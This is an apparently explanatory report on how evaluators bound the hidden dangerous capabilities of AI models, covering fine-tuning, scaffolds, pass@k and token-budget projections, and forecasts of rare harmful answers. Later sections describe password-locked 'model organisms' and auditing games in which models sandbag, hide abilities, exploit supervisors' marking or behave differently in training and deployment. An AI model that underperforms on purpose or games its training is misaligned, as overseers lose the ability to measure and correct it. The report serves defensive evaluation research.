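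They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for both and a command line for cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they trained it on easier hacking exercises, used a second set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

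In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on several tests, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of the four internal tests and below o3 on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the score on the professional exercises slightly, but the change was within the noise. Training on successful examples, or having the model choose among several possible actions at each step, added at most four points.

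OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High either, and OpenAI released the weights. This conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, so any error in that judgement would carry over to the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's trainers probably had better tools than most attackers, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of prompts. But Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they did no further pre-training, which might have added knowledge.

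Wallace and colleagues' account of the cybersecurity failures gives another reason for doubt. The model often misjudged time limits, had trouble with the format of its tools, or gave up too soon and guessed. Under METR's guidelines, some of these would count as spurious failures that evaluators should fix. Wallace and colleagues instead attribute them to a lack of general ability as an agent, which remained despite the model's extensive earlier training. They may be right, but a better scaffold would have tested that explanation. In the simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints, so the test could not detect improvements too small to produce a first success.

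Before OpenAI applied the method to gpt-oss, METR (2025) reviewed it using a draft of the paper and results from another model. METR made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. It counts eight of the 17 as implemented and one as partly addressed. The review covered only changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's published account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft but says its conclusions did not change.

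OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clearly what would count as High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders cannot check whether it set its criteria before it saw the scores. METR suggests sharing the thresholds with the public or external reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

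### A second team

A second team can go further than a reviewer by trying techniques the first team missed. For the exam, the university could give another group the same model, tuning problems and budget, without showing them the first group's work. Each group would freeze its method, and a third party would run both on the same unseen problems. The second group could then try to improve the first group's scaffold, which would require another set of unseen problems for scoring.

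If the second group scores clearly higher, the first group's score was too low by at least the difference. If it doesn't, the result is encouraging, but two groups that have read the same papers may have missed the same things. The university could reduce this risk by choosing a second group with a different background, such as students who enter programming contests.

The overlap between the changes each group found gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first group found 12 changes that raised the score, the second found 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's changes. If it also found half of all useful changes, there are 20 in total, and the two groups found 16 and missed 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

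The estimate of four missing changes is probably too low. Both groups will find the obvious improvements, which makes the overlap larger than if all the changes were equally easy to find. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the missing changes would improve performance, and one of them could add more than the other 16 combined.

METR (2026) also compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. It resampled the results many times and estimated each model's time horizon from each sample. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more complex scaffold with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

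METR's scaffolds were therefore not obviously behind the commercial ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI built those products for their customers and were not trying to beat METR on these tasks. A team that spent several weeks on that goal might have done better.

### Looking back at older models

Evaluators can also measure how far later methods raised an older model's original score. This is the most direct evidence about future methods, because people had time to invent methods the original evaluators had not thought of.

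Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, offers a rough example. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for it ranging from 33.6% with one scaffold to 53.6% with another. Starace reports that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation, a difference of 29 points.

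Not all of that difference comes from elicitation. Anthropic released two versions of the model under the same name in 2024, and the second was better at programming. The highest scores come from a public leaderboard, where teams could tune their methods on the same 500 problems used to score them.

A controlled version would use one fixed set of weights and a private set of tasks. Evaluators would record the score at release, then rerun the model every six months with the best methods published since. Open-weight models suit this best, because companies eventually withdraw access to closed ones. For gpt-oss, evaluators could start from OpenAI's fine-tuned version, if the company shared it privately, and measure how much newer methods raise its score.

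Applying an old model's gain to a new one requires a forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. It also predicted that weak elicitation would reach 90% about two years after strong elicitation. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, it predicted a smaller gap, 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong.

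The best published score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, about six points below the forecast for strong elicitation. The forecast for weak elicitation was much further off. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold. The gap between these scores was about four points, compared with the predicted 33.

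Mini-SWE-agent may be better than the simple scaffold the forecasters had in mind, and faulty tests limited the highest possible score. But developers had probably also trained their models to do much of what scaffolds used to do for them. If so, the gains on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were a poor guide to the margin Claude Opus 4.5 needed on the same benchmark.

### Which designs estimate the gap

| Design | Model | Gain | Uncertainty |
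|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training, same scaffold | GPT-4 | 25 points | ±2 and ±6 points on the two scores |
| Four scaffolds of increasing complexity | GPT-4 | 8 points | Not statistically significant |
| Three scaffolds, harder GAIA questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 points, or 14 if spoiled runs count as failures | Tools also differed |
| Standard scaffold and Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5 points | One published score for each |
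| New prompt and fresh copies of the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Score roughly doubled | One kind of task, five judges |
| Fine-tuning for cybersecurity | gpt-oss-120b | Slight | Within the noise |
| Scaffolds built by other teams | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | No clear gain | Better in 50.7% and 14.5% of resamples |
| Later methods on an older model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 to 29 points | Model version may have changed |

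The comparisons of prompts and scaffolds show only that the gap was at least as large as the measured gain, and not even that if the gain is within the noise. Fine-tuning for the dangerous ability also gives only a lower limit by itself. Fine-tuning can support an upper limit for attackers who have less skill, data and computing power than the evaluators, if the evaluators can show that they used those advantages well.

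A second team that resembles the attacker can estimate how much such an attacker would add to the first team's score with today's methods. Retesting an older model with newer methods estimates the gap that developed over a known period. Both estimates can be too low, because another team might have done better.

Using a second team is the more useful design for the exam, because the students have only one term to prepare. If a group of good programmers with 100 hours each raised the first group's score by eight points, the registered margin of five points would be too small. Evaluating an open-weight model that people could misuse for years would also require evidence from older models, since the most effective methods may not exist yet.

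## Projecting results to more attempts and larger budgets

An evaluator's hardware limits the token budget of a test, but an attacker with rented servers may make thousands of attempts or leave one running for weeks. Evaluators who cannot match this have to project their results beyond the budget they tested. They can use standard statistics to project the results of repeating the same attempt, but for longer attempts they have to extrapolate from trends, which has misled evaluators before.

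### Repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 2% chance per attempt becomes an 87% chance over 100 attempts.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard estimate for a task on which the model succeeded in s of b attempts:

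pass@k ≈ 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

Here C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from b, so the estimate is the share of k-attempt groups that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is about 60%. The estimate works only for k up to b, and it is zero for every k if none of the b attempts succeeded.

Pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of each task's pass@k. A common mistake is to average p across the tasks first and put the result into the formula. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average p is 10%, and the formula gives 99.5% for 50 attempts. The correct answer is 50%, because the model can't solve the other half however many attempts it gets.

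Averaging first can hide a serious danger, even though it gives too high a score whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves one of 100 tasks and never solves the others. The average p is 1%, and the formula gives about 10% for ten attempts, but an attacker who needs only that one task will succeed on the first attempt.

Differences in difficulty between tasks also change the shape of the curve. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on a single task, but the average over many tasks shrinks much more slowly because the hardest tasks remain unsolved long after the others. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after nine attempts, compared with 0.2% for a single task with a 50% success rate.

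*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on 128 maths problems and in repeated attempts to get harmful answers from commercial models. The exception was the small model Llama 3 8B, which gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the budget. Because no hard prompts remained to slow the decline, the average failure rate of these attempts fell faster for Llama 3 8B than for the other models.

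The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that the grader makes no mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, a task the model cannot do has a 63% chance of appearing solved within 1,000 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method.

### When the model never succeeds

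Suppose a model fails all n attempts at a task. The 95% upper bound on p is the success rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 failures, the bound is about 2.95%. An attacker with 100 independent attempts could then succeed with a probability of up to

1 − (1 − 0.0295)^100 ≈ 95%.

Suppose attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and all of the evaluators' attempts fail. The 95% upper confidence bound on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of attempts is then also 95%. A hundred failures in a row are therefore little reassurance against someone who can try 100 times.

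To hold that attacker below 10% at the same confidence, the evaluators need

n ≥ 100 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) ≈ 2,843.3,

which means 2,844 attempts without a success.

| Attacker's attempts | Failures needed to hold the attacker below 10% | Failures needed to hold the attacker below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 28,434 | 298,073 |

A single success in 2,844 attempts would raise the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success from 10% to about 15%. To allow for one success and keep the bound at 10%, evaluators need about 4,500 attempts. They should register both the number of attempts and the number of successes they will tolerate. Otherwise, they could keep adding attempts after a success until the bound looked acceptable.

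All the attempts must be at the same task. If the model fails 100 different tasks once each, the evaluators can say that its average success rate is below 2.95%, but the bound for any one of those tasks is 95%, because a single failure rules out very little. The bound for each task matters because an attacker can choose the task on which the model does best.

These bounds cover only sampling error under one elicitation method, so they don't limit what a better method could achieve. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1%, which gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A new scaffold that increased the rate to 1% would raise that chance to 63%, and the evaluators could not have discovered this by running the old scaffold thousands of times.

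### Longer attempts

An attacker can also give each attempt more tokens. In 2026, the UK's AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much this helps with hacking, and AISI published the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each used part of its own private task set to compare models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the history so the model could keep working within its limited memory.

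In AISI's tests, the average success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of the tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. To illustrate how a result could cross a capability threshold, AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside hacking.

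Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens is about 2.3 doublings, so the models solved roughly another 3.4% of the tasks per doubling. If that trend continued, an attacker with 500 million tokens per attempt would solve a further 11% of the tasks. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60, so many attackers could afford ten times as much.

Evaluators have more trouble with the number of runs. At $10 each, 2,844 attempts at one task would cost about $28,000. Making that many attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises in the set McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $2 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, so the longest tasks are likely to need the largest budgets.

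Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which it is lowest.

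The per-attempt budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for imitating an attacker who wants many cheap successes. It is too small for imitating one who needs a single success and has only one try, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the target. Suppose a $20 attempt succeeds 5% of the time and an $80 attempt succeeds 8% of the time. The $20 attempts cost $400 per success and the $80 attempts cost $1,000, but an attacker with one try would pay $80 for the higher chance of success.

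### One long run or ten short ones

An attacker with ten times the evaluators' budget can make ten attempts of the tested length or one attempt ten times as long. The evaluators can use pass@k to estimate the result of ten attempts, but they have no data on the longer attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at a fixed total budget by dividing it into one, two, five or ten runs.

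| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most on the questions that models answer without tools. On FrontierMath, it began to help only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the model had made enough progress. The three newest of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Whether to split the budget therefore depends on both the task and the model, and evaluators should test both approaches before projecting results from either.

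### Flat curves that start rising again

Some curves level off, which can look like evidence that a larger budget would not help. In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, the agents' scores had leveled off by 500,000 tokens per task. METR could work out their scores at smaller budgets from the same runs because it had not told the agents how many tokens they had.

The plateau was real for those agents, but later ones did not show it. AISI's newer models were still improving at 100 times that budget. The two studies also used different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but AISI saw a similar contrast between older and newer models on the same tasks. It attributes the early plateaus to models that lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. It also notes that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks still improves little with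 very large budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar split on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early and most of the later ones kept improving. On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack on a computer network, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. The oldest seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was already completing most of the steps.

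A plateau can be misleading even for a single model. On HealthBench, giving one run more than 16,000 tokens added almost nothing, yet ten separate runs raised the share of questions solved by 28 points. Rules for ending a run can also flatten a curve. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs were stopped automatically because the model kept repeating similar answers. A scaffold that made the model try something different might have kept the curve rising.

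A plateau is also hard to establish with few runs. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve as

g = [score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀(2)

and treat growth as weak if g is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That corresponds to a rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling. They ran each model five times on each of 12 FrontierMath problems under each feedback condition, or 60 runs. One extra success in the second half of the budget would raise the score by 1.7 points and g to 5.5. Even with no late successes at all, the 95% upper bound on g would be about 16. McFadyen and colleagues present their threshold as a descriptive convention, and evaluators should not treat it as proof that a larger budget would add nothing.

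### Testing a forecast on a larger budget

Before relying on a trend, evaluators can test it on results they already have by fitting a curve to the scores at smaller budgets and comparing its forecast with the measured score at a larger one. Suppose a model scores 14% at 2.5 million tokens, 20% at 5 million and 26% at 10 million. A gain of six points per doubling predicts 38% at 40 million. If the measured score is 37%, the evaluators have some reason to expect about 50% at 160 million, two doublings later. If it is 29%, the curve is flattening and they should not use the straight line.

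One success does not justify projecting much further. The same line would pass 100% after eleven more doublings, so the trend must flatten before then. The points on such a curve also come from the same runs, so every success at 5 million tokens counts again at 10 million. This makes the curve look smoother than the evidence warrants. Evaluators can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole tasks and refitting the curve each time.

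Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts of pass@k on programming problems, maths problems and a set of harmful requests, comparing forecasts from small samples with the results of 10,000 actual attempts per problem. The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of k and pass@k, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method uses beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to estimate how success rates vary between problems, and makes more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes. It forecast at least as well as the older methods in every setting they tried.

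Any forecast for more attempts has to assume something about the hardest tasks, because no method can recover information that the sample doesn't contain. That assumption can determine the result. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and fails the other 50 in ten attempts each. Its success rate per attempt on those 50 might be zero or 0.1%. At 0.1%, it would still fail all 500 attempts 61% of the time, so the evaluators can't tell which rate is true. With 1,000 attempts per task, the model would solve 50% of the whole set if the rate is zero and about 82% if it is 0.1%.

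A good forecast for one model may also fail for the next. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then did better than that trend predicted. The trend had looked stable, since leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check shows whether an estimate depends too heavily on one old model, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

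### Forecasting rare successes

Attackers sometimes gain an advantage by trying many different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. The researchers used the most effective prompts in a small sample to forecast how effective the best prompt would be in a much larger sample.

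Let Q(n) be the success rate that one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d × ln(n)

and fits c and d to the ten best prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a success rate of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 1%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 will exceed 4.6% and one in 100,000 will exceed 13%.

Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were within that range, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. If the forecast success rate is 1%, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%. An attacker who used that prompt 100 times would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and would almost certainly succeed in the second.

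The method also assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the evaluators and don't adapt when they fail. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which is easier than checking whether a full answer would be useful. The forecasts are for a model that usually refuses, but an inability argument is about what the model can do once it stops refusing. To support that argument, evaluators would do better to remove the refusals and test the ability directly.

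Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a success. On their benchmarks, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

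Rewording a request slightly could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Importance sampling also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. To use it to measure an ability, they would need an altered version of the model that sometimes succeeds at the task. If every altered version fails, the method gives an estimate of zero and no useful bound.

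When a model never succeeds at a task, making the task easier may help with forecasting. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution and measured how their scores rose as they received more of it. They fitted one curve relating scores to both model size and the amount of help, and used it to forecast how larger models would score without help. Their median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for forecasts based only on unaided scores.

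They forecast the effect of larger models, not of more attempts or tokens. But evaluators could try something similar with the simulated networks on which every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests scored zero without hints. They could start the model partway through the attack and record how much help it needs at each token budget. If the model needs less help as the budget grows, a zero on the full task is weak evidence that a larger budget would also fail. Nobody has yet shown that these measurements can predict the budget at which a model would first succeed without help.

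### Forecasts that evaluators can register and score

Evaluators should register a projection's method, input data, predicted value and interval before they collect the data that will test it.

| Projection | What to register | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with more tokens | Forecast for 50 million tokens, based on runs of up to 10 million | Run a random sample of the tasks at 50 million |
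| Success over more attempts | Forecast of pass@1,000, based on 50 attempts per task | Make 1,000 attempts at some randomly chosen tasks |
| Rarity of success after 2,844 failures | Upper bound of 0.105% on p | Make another 2,844 attempts; seven or more successes would contradict the bound |
| Best of many prompts | Forecast for 100,000 prompts, based on 1,000 | Test the larger set, or check records of use after release |
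| Gain from future methods | Forecast of the score on a stated date | Retest the same model then, with the best published methods |

The evaluators should choose the tasks for the larger test at random and in advance. If they chose only tasks that the model had nearly solved, they would overestimate the gain from a larger budget, and if they chose only tasks that it had no hope of solving, they would underestimate the gain.

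One correct forecast is weak evidence that a method works. If evaluators register 90% intervals, about nine results in ten should fall inside them. If six of 20 independent results fall outside, the intervals were probably too narrow, because accurate intervals would produce six or more misses only about 1% of the time. Evaluators should report results above and below the intervals separately, because forecasts that are too low can make a dangerous model look safe. The plan should also state what happens after a miss. If the model scores above the interval, evaluators should stop using the projection for that decision and either test at the attacker's full budget or report that they have no bound at that budget.

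Evaluators can score most of these forecasts before a release, but they can't score the forecast about future methods until after the developer has made its release decision. That result can therefore only improve the margin for a later model.

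## Testing the method on models that hide known abilities

Evaluators rarely know the best score a model could reach, so they can't tell how close their method came to it. They can measure this on a model whose hidden ability they already know. Researchers train a copy of a model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. A team without the password tries to raise the score, then compares its result with the score the model gets with the password. Researchers call these copies "model organisms" because they stand in for models that might one day hide abilities by themselves.

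### The recovery measure

The locked score is what the model gets without the password, and the true score is what it gets with it. The evaluators' success is the share of the difference that they recover:

recovery = (elicited score − locked score) / (true score − locked score)

If the locked score is 10%, the elicited score 40% and the true score 60%, recovery is

(40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 60%.

The missing 20 points are an elicitation gap that the evaluators can measure directly.

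Recovery can be imprecise, especially when the hidden ability is small. If each score in this example comes from 100 separate tasks, the 95% confidence interval for recovery runs from about 37% to 83%, even treating the 50-point difference between the locked and true scores as exact. With a locked score of 40%, an elicited score of 46% and a true score of 50%, recovery is also 60%, but the interval runs from below zero to almost 200%. Evaluators should therefore hide a large ability and report all three scores alongside recovery.

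Recovery can also exceed 100%, because the "true" score is only what the model scores when given the password, and another method may do better.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test. The locked models answered like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, without using the password.

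On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. On the fault-finding task, scores stayed well below the true score regardless of the number of demonstrations, probably because the model could not imitate that style of answer well.

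The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their true level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself, often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject, so training had few correct answers to reward.

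### More resistant models

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of techniques on password-locked models, including some made more resistant by circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so for programming. Steering, which adds a fixed change to the model's internal values, failed.

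Le and colleagues built eleven password-locked models and recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice science questions by fine-tuning them. They got almost the same result, 94% to 101%, without training, by setting a few internal values to the levels they take when the model answers honestly. The second method needs some examples of honest answers, which evaluators of a real sandbagging model might not have. When they obtained the examples without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

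Fine-tuning did much worse in another follow-up. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on password-locked and resistant versions of Mistral, using the two designs from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives plain accuracy, not recovery.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Resistant, base | Resistant, instruct |
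|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Fine-tuning all the parameters scored about 30 points below simple prompting on the password-locked models. The choice of demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues say they drew their demonstrations from a general-knowledge test, while the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* hid knowledge of hazardous subjects. Fine-tuning on one kind of task may not recover an ability the model hides on another.

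Their results also varied widely between repeated runs. When they instructed a different model, Qwen3-32B, to underperform on general-knowledge questions, full fine-tuning raised its score to an average of 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. A team that fine-tuned the model only once could easily have concluded that it was hiding little of its ability. Evaluators should register several fine-tuning runs and use the tuning set to choose the best one.

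The scoring method can make recovery look better than it is. On a resistant model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, Le and colleagues recovered 89% when they scored only which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent answers. A model that can pick the right letter but not write a usable explanation would be of little help to an attacker who needs instructions.

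### The auditing games

Evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied this harder case at AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five evaluations.

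The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The rules may have encouraged overconfidence, because the team could win only by assigning a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

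One of the benign models was small but had extra layers that did nothing, so the blue team took it for a large model and found its mistakes suspicious. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weaker model. The team had no principled way to tell suspicious gains from ordinary ones, because unrelated prompts, including Bible verses, could raise a benign model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

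The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned four of the five, using a single correct demonstration of a task each time, and had no time to train the fifth. Cedar improved sharply, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It had suspected the other sandbagger, Oak, in the first round, but cleared it after training on other tasks failed to raise its hacking score. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises where it underperformed.

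After the game, the researchers confirmed that training on one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by 13 points, so recovery was about 270%, and training had evidently done more than undo the sandbagging. The 35-point gain is also biased upwards, because the training length was chosen using the evaluation itself rather than a separate tuning set.

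Training improved benign models too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because they could copy winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way. So although training drew full performance from both sandbaggers, it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do can report the higher score either way, but those checking for deception need to tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

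Other methods did less well, and training the models to stop refusing harmful requests produced no gains. A helpful-only model can therefore still hide an ability. *The Elicitation Game* had reported success with such training, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work often used training data closer to the tests.

Adding noise to the models' parameters also gave disappointing results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had called it a reliable, model-agnostic signal of sandbagging, on the theory that noise disrupts the hiding more than the ability. In AISI's tests, the best score with noise was on average 9% higher than the normal score on tasks where models sandbagged, and 4% higher on tasks where they did not. The difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. On the eleven models that Le and colleagues built, noise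 recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance.

### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

These experiments can test an argument from Clymer's essay for Redwood Research about when fine-tuning gives a trustworthy upper limit on a model that might underperform deliberately. It has three steps:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
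2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training then removes the underperformance it penalises.

The first step can fail when there are too few tasks, because random assignment makes the training and test sets alike only when there are many. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, one of which measures whether the model can collude with other models, and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. A model might sandbag only on the collusion task, because it is strategically important, and that task has an even chance of being in the test set. If it is, the model would never be trained on the task it sandbags, and its low score would look like inability.

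The first step can also fail because the developer deliberately uses different tasks for training and testing. Training directly on a dangerous skill may teach it to a model that lacked it, as happened with noughts and crosses. Using different tasks avoids this, but the model can then sandbag only on the test tasks.

Cedar sandbagged on many tasks, and training it on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but that fine-tuning on tasks outside the locked set had little effect. Evaluators who suspect narrow sandbagging therefore have to train on the dangerous task itself, even though this may teach the model new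 skills.

Even when the tasks match, the model may be able to tell training from testing. Clymer warns that a model might recognise that a person wrote the demonstration, imitate it during training, and still underperform when it continues its own text. He suggests mixing human and model text within each demonstration so that the model can't tell whose words come next.

The second step fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. Clymer gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training an agent to work like a person could make it worse, and its low score would reflect the demonstrator's strategy. People can partly make up for this by taking more time, such as a week to prepare or judge something the model does in five minutes. But for some abilities, such as hiding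 messages in ordinary text, they may not know which strategies a model would be good at.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested this step on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, with weaker models as the supervisors. Fine-tuning on a moderately weaker model's answers recovered nearly all the hidden performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning alone was not enough, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards recovered the rest. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning almost always led the models to exploit mistakes in the supervisor's marking. The combination failed if the models could distinguish training from deployment, because they performed well in training and sandbagged again in deployment.

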